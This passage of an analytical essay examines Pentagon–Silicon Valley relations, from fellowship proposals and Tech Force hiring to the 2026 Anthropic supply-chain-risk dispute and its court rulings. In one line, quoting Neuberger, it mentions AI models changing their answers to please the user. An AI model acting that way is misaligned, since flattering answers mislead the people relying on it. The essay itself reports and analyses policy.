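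Zegart and Childs suggested that Congress hold hearings and write the best proposals into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. If Congress did nothing, they said, the Pentagon should create a Rapid Capabilities Office for civilian talent, like the one it had for developing new technology.

The essay closes with the precedent of the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The act paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages and for low-cost student loans. Zegart and Childs write that the number of college students more than doubled within a decade, "supercharging" American breakthroughs in space. Enrolment did roughly double, but the act was only one of several causes. The first baby boomers, born in 1946, reached college age in 1964. States were also opening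 public colleges, Congress passed another large student aid law in 1965, and young men could postpone the draft by staying enrolled. A student who entered college on one of the act's first loans in 1959 would normally have graduated in 1963, early enough to work on the Moon landing but too late to work on John Glenn's 1962 orbital flight.

The act is also a precedent for training a very large number of students through schools and universities, which Zegart and Childs don't propose. They complain that engineers can skip the cybersecurity course, but they don't ask universities to require it. They also propose nothing for the members of Congress who had struggled to question Mark Zuckerberg. TechCongress does more to address that part of the training gap than fellows in military offices would.

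### What a fellowship can't fix

If Rachel Olney was right that start-ups avoid the Pentagon because it takes too long to buy anything, a fellowship there wouldn't solve the problem, because a founder who had enjoyed one would face the same wait as everyone else. Even after the recent boom in military start-ups, the 100 leading venture-backed defence companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, according to Silicon Valley Defense Group figures cited in Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*. Fellows can work on slow purchasing from inside, and one of the 2022 group was to map acquisition funds and legal powers across the Pentagon, but a one-year fellow's advice has little power to change how the Pentagon buys.

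Raj Shah, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Additional and Dissenting Views* that procurement reform had a similar limit, because business contracts alone could not close the divide. In 1960, Stanford and MIT had each produced more than 100 officers a year through student military training, but by the time he wrote, each produced fewer than a dozen. Shah wanted to reopen military bases in technology centres such as Boston and San Francisco, and to expand the reserves so that engineers could serve without giving up their careers. Bases would put far more engineers in touch with military families than a fellowship could, but they would also cost far more. His evidence that this would work is mostly his own experience of growing up near a large air base and becoming the first in his family to join the armed forces.

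Exchanges with industry also create conflicts of interest, which Zegart and Childs don't discuss. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. According to Fang, Sankar had suggested the idea. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four would not withdraw from business dealings with the Pentagon. The Army replied that they made no purchasing decisions. Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, along with analysts and congressional aides, and found strong support for bringing such people into uniform, but nearly all of those interviewed had misgivings about how the Army had done it.

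The Army added three more executives in June 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first four with advice on munitions supply chains, investment in Army factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. An Army spokesman now says that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. This presumably governs what they do in uniform, for at least 112 hours a year, and leaves them free to do business with the Pentagon the rest of the time. The rule will be hard to apply to Sankar because Palantir has an $823 million Army contract for intelligence software, and much advice about military data could affect its sales. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, has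 urged the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments.

New graduates would also have conflicts of interest, though smaller ones than executives with shares to protect. Under the essay's plan, a fellow with a deferred job at Amazon could have worked in the defence secretary's office while Amazon was bidding for the JEDI contract.

The remedies do little about engineers who have heard the military's case and still refuse. In *The Pentagon Is Flubbing Its Pitch to Silicon Valley*, Joyner and Bernius (2019) were responding to General Dunford and Frank Hoffman, not to the essay, but their advice applies to it too. They argue that Pentagon leaders must listen to technology executives if they want the executives to listen to them. They trace the industry's distrust of the military to the counterculture, whose members came to see computers as a way around established power. They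 also recall that Dow Chemical kept making napalm during the Vietnam War out of a sense of patriotic duty. The contract was worth $5 million and, by the estimate they quote, probably cost Dow billions.

Joyner and Bernius are less convincing about what engineers believe. They had no poll of Silicon Valley, so they extrapolated from Gallup's figures for liberals and graduates and guessed that a "minuscule percentage" of technology workers felt a strong affinity for America. RAND later found broad support among engineers for defending the country, which is hard to reconcile with that guess. Joyner and Bernius also tell the Pentagon to listen, but they end by recommending a better pitch, a humanitarian warning that the Chinese government will use these technologies to oppress its people. An engineer could accept that warning and still not want to build targeting software.

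The essay proposes letting fellows choose their projects, which respects such a refusal better than any pitch does. But this would not have satisfied the Google employees who signed the Maven letter, because they wanted to decide what their company would build, not only what they worked on themselves.

### Recruitment since 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mostly wanted people who would spend their careers in government. It proposed career tracks for technical staff, modelled on the Army's Medical Corps, and a US Digital Service Academy, a university whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian service. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair, said the academy was for people who wanted to serve in government "as a career", MeriTalk reported. The commission's proposed National Reserve Digital Corps was closer to Roper's idea, since its members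 would work part-time, for at least 38 days a year. Congress does not appear to have created either the academy or the reserve corps.

Nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, which the essay treats as a sign of progress, resigned in April 2025 under pressure from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, as Chatterjee reported in *Pentagon’s ‘SWAT team of nerds’ resigns en masse*. The office had only 14 employees by then, and twelve asked to leave, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025). "Either we die quickly or we die slowly," its director, Jennifer Hay, said. The service had attracted engineers, but a new administration drove them out. Zegart and Childs assume that engineers who return to industry will speak well of the government, but they can also return with bad experiences.

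The administration's wider cuts pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, set out to recruit new ones through its US Tech Force, which offers early-career technologists two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. MeriTalk reported that Scott Kupor, the office's director, pitched it as a chance to do good for the country and advance a career. That pitch is much closer to what the Stanford students had asked for than Rogers's speech was. Fellows can afterwards apply for jobs at partner companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to The Washington Times (2025). The partners also lend the government some of their own workers, FedScoop reported, which again creates conflicts of interest.

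Tech Force hired slowly. It aimed for 1,000 people in its first cohort, but only ten had started by May 2026 and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, complained that agencies took too long to bring in people they had already chosen. Even so, Tech Force took on as many engineers in less than a year as the essay's fellowship would have in ten. Its recruits work for agencies across the government, and few are likely to work directly with a general. A Pentagon branch that opened in mid-2026 plans to hire hundreds more with skills in AI and data systems, as Jamison reported in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026).

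Washington has not settled whether these engineers should return to industry as ambassadors or stay in government as lifers. Kupor has said he wants them to see that they can take their skills to the private sector, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). A House bill of November 2026 would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent government jobs, as Newhouse reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (2026). The first two-year terms end in 2028, so nobody yet knows how many fellows will go to industry or what they will tell their colleagues there.

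## Dependence on private AI companies and Zegart's later views

In 2018 the Pentagon could not persuade Google to renew a contract. Zegart and Childs had written about this kind of problem, in which the government can't get technology companies to help. In 2026 the problem was different because the Pentagon depended on a company it didn't control. It was already running Anthropic's AI models on its classified networks, and it wanted the company to give up its say over how the military used them. Goodwill and better recruiting might win over a reluctant supplier, but they don't determine who decides what the military may do with a willing supplier's product.

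### The companies' return to military work

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security. Zegart and Childs had wanted Google to take this position six years earlier.

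Other companies had already moved toward military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In December it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Nextgov reported that the service had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Investors also backed defence technology. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion.

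### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, worked with the military. Its models were the first of their kind on classified military networks, according to Toh and Mullins in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions were in its original contract with the Pentagon, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*.

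In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. This account comes from a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

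Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. A promise to obey the law would not have met the surveillance concern, because American law lets the government buy data about citizens from commercial brokers. AI makes it practical to analyse such data in bulk, and jasmi.news cites reporting that a Pentagon plan to do this was the real sticking point.

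Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made most of its case. He argued that a private company should not set the military's rules, and he feared that Anthropic might cut the military off. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. In a memorandum summarised by Bot Mutiny, Michael said the question had created "material doubts" about whether the company might shut its software down. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Michael's argument about who sets the rules is stronger than his fear of a cut-off, because that fear rested on an executive's question and not on any interruption of service.

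Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude in the operation, according to WBUR (2026). The formal determination followed on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Rosen (2026) noted in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that no American company had received such a designation before.

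Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the designation contradictory because the military was using Claude in Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). But the military could consider Claude risky and still need it until a replacement arrived. Its use of Claude in Iran is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic advance notice.

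Employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the same demand. They asked for less than the Maven letter had, but still had little success. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*, and Google later agreed to a deal for classified work. Toh and Mullins write that the new agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

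### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin largely blocked the government's measures in March and struck them down on 27 August, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her ruling also covered Donald Trump's ban on Anthropic across the government and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. It left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) treats this as the central point, arguing that a customer may reject a supplier's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for offering them.

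On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

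Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought the term covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is persuasive because every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests and releases new versions. On Katsas's reading, the Pentagon could treat almost any of those refusals as a supply chain risk. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, saying that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.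 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force until the full court acts.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon had costs too, but it could replace its supplier. Its technology chief told Constantin (2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*) that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September 2026. Toh and Mullins doubt that the military has stopped relying on Claude, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March. If the official figure is right, the Pentagon depends much more on a small group of AI companies than on any one of them, and it has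 a great deal of power over each.

The threat of designation could still reopen the divide between Silicon Valley and Washington. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that it might make technology companies more cautious about government work. The deals with OpenAI and Google suggest that it has not deterred the largest companies, but a start-up deciding whether to enter the government market has less to lose by staying out.

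### Whether the three gaps explain the dispute

The civil-military gap explains little about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought military work, and the dispute over contract terms arose because the two were already working together.

The two sides were also of the same generation. In February 2026 Hegseth was 45 and Amodei was 43. Michael's career fits the essay's theory even less well. He had been a White House Fellow in the defence secretary's office, then a senior executive at Uber, before he returned to the Pentagon. The essay's fellowship was meant to produce careers like his so that the two worlds would understand each other, and he may well have understood Anthropic.

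The training gap explains more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, describes a version of it in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). She writes that AI companies know little about classified threats or about proportionality, the rule in the laws of war that limits harm to civilians, while officials know little about how AI fails, for instance when a model changes its answers to please the user. Engineers and officers could make progress together on whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, since that is partly a technical question. But training officials in computer science would not settle whether the Pentagon should be free to analyse purchased data on Americans, which is a question of what a government ought to be allowed to do.

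The essay's remark that the two sides could not trust each other holds up best. Michael took an executive's question about one operation as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. More contact might have prevented that suspicion, but it would not have removed the disagreement over terms, which both sides had stated clearly.

### Zegart's position since 2018

Zegart does not appear to have taken a public side in the Anthropic dispute, but her views on technology companies and the state, which have changed since the essay, are relevant to it.

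In a 2021 Hoover Institution interview, Zegart put much more of the blame on the Pentagon. During the Cold War, she said, the government usually innovated first and industry followed. The Air Force and NASA bought computer chips when few others could afford them, and the Pentagon built the forerunner of the internet. Now most innovation starts in private companies, and the government struggles to adopt it. She said the Pentagon's many innovation offices were evidence that "the mothership is broken", and complained that the F-35 fighter had taken 28 years to get from first idea to operation. This brought her closer to the view of Rachel Olney, who had blamed slow purchasing for the rift all along.

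She still held to the cultural explanation. She wanted technology companies to care much more about the country that had let them prosper, and suggested that investors who judge companies on their environmental and social record might also consider national security. She preferred such incentives to regulation. She also traced much of the industry's distrust to the contractor Edward Snowden's leak of NSA secrets in 2013. Soon after the leak, she had taken congressional staff to a large technology company, where an executive told them he saw them the same way he saw China's army, because he was trying to keep both out of his systems.

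In the interview, Zegart describes a year-long course with 24 Stanford undergraduates and eight fellows from the military and the State Department. Her team asked both groups what kept them up at night. The students talked a lot about climate change and domestic politics, and the fellows about competition between great powers. This is limited evidence on the divide, because the groups were tiny and the students had enrolled in a course on foreign policy. She found the students quite open to changing their minds.

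Her book *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022) examines how the shift towards private technology affects intelligence agencies. Shortly before its publication, she told the Combating Terrorism Center that the agencies faced an "adapt-or-fail" moment like the one on 9/11. She said new technologies were producing more threats, faster-moving events, more data, more customers for intelligence and more competitors in gathering it. Companies are among both the new customers and the new competitors. Technology platforms need intelligence to defend themselves, and private groups can now collect and analyse information that only governments once could.

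In the same interview she narrowed her idea of "ambassadors" who move between government and industry. She said the government could train its own programmers and educate its senior leaders, and needed outsiders mainly for the most advanced work. For doctoral students she suggested a policy boot camp of a couple of weeks, much shorter than the essay's year-long fellowship. She also worried that universities had too few people left to teach the next generation, because two thirds of those who finished AI doctorates in 2019 had gone into industry. She wanted the government to pay for researchers and computing power on campus.

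In *The Crumbling Foundations of American Strength*, a 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs, Zegart widened that concern into an argument that national power increasingly rests on knowledge and that the United States was neglecting the education and research that produce it. At a 2025 event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *From AI to Microchips to Robotics*, she called the federal government the only patient investor in research on a large scale. She also said that inventors, investors and the leaders of technology companies were policymakers too, which raises the question of who can hold executives to account. The 2018 essay had used "policymakers" to mean people in Washington who needed engineers to explain things to them.

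In October 2026, Zegart discussed the dependence on private AI companies with Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. According to Morgan's summary of the conversation, *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (2026), expertise in the most advanced technologies increasingly rests with private companies, creating blind spots that could expose the United States to a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China. The two also discussed why advanced AI models need independent testing, and what that summer's hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed about concentrated corporate power.

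Zegart's support for independent testing marks a change of emphasis from 2021, when she hoped to encourage companies to do the right thing instead of regulating them. In the Anthropic dispute, an outside assessment of how often Claude fails at military tasks would have given both sides better evidence than the company's word, though it could not have settled the surveillance question.

The Pentagon could cite Zegart's wish that companies put the national interest first, and her unease in 2021 at one person controlling a platform with "no accountability to voters". Anthropic's supporters could cite her warning to the Combating Terrorism Center that access to Americans' data requires trust, oversight and guardrails.

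### Rebuilding capacity or setting clearer rules

Toh and Mullins agree with Zegart that the government has lost ground to private companies, but they think much of this loss was the government's own choice. In the Second World War, they write, government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government gave up its own ability to develop technology, maintain systems and manage purchases, believing that competition would make innovation cheaper and faster. Defence companies then merged into a few dominant firms, and costs did not fall.

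Their best example is the Maven Smart System, a military planning platform that grew out of Project Maven. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. It combines data from military sensors, commercial brokers and the open web with AI tools that use the data to recommend targets. The military rents much of this technology, which limits its ability to inspect or change it.

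Zegart wants the Pentagon to adopt commercial technology faster, but Toh and Mullins think the military became dependent by buying it without in-house expertise. The F-35, which Zegart uses as an example of slowness, also supports their argument, because the Pentagon failed to secure much of the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft and relies heavily on the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

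Toh and Mullins propose that the government rebuild its capacity to develop and oversee the most important parts of its AI, especially the data systems, and accept the cost and inefficiency. They don't propose that it stop buying commercial products. Their plan would make it easier to change suppliers, but the Pentagon would probably still rent the most advanced models, so it would still have to negotiate terms with the companies that make them.

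Neuberger is more concerned with who writes those terms. She became the NSA's first chief risk officer shortly after Snowden's leaks, and concluded from the experience that security agencies must disclose enough for an informed citizen to believe they respect the constitution. She writes that officials must always ask whether something is wise as well as lawful, because law trails technology. Yet she thinks Anthropic overreached when it pressed for limits beyond the law. In her view, a company has no responsibility for protecting the country, and Anthropic should have gone to Congress if it thought the law inadequate.

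Zegart's two positions are compatible only if someone in government asks whether a lawful use is wise. She finds it unclear why the Pentagon wanted to use AI on commercial data about Americans, since the FBI would normally handle that kind of domestic counterterrorism work. Congress could have settled the matter, but Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that it remained largely absent. Neuberger also wants a permanent version of the listening tour that followed Google's exit from Maven. She credits that tour with the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI. Under her plan, the companies would explain what their models can and can't do, and elected officials would decide how the military may use them.
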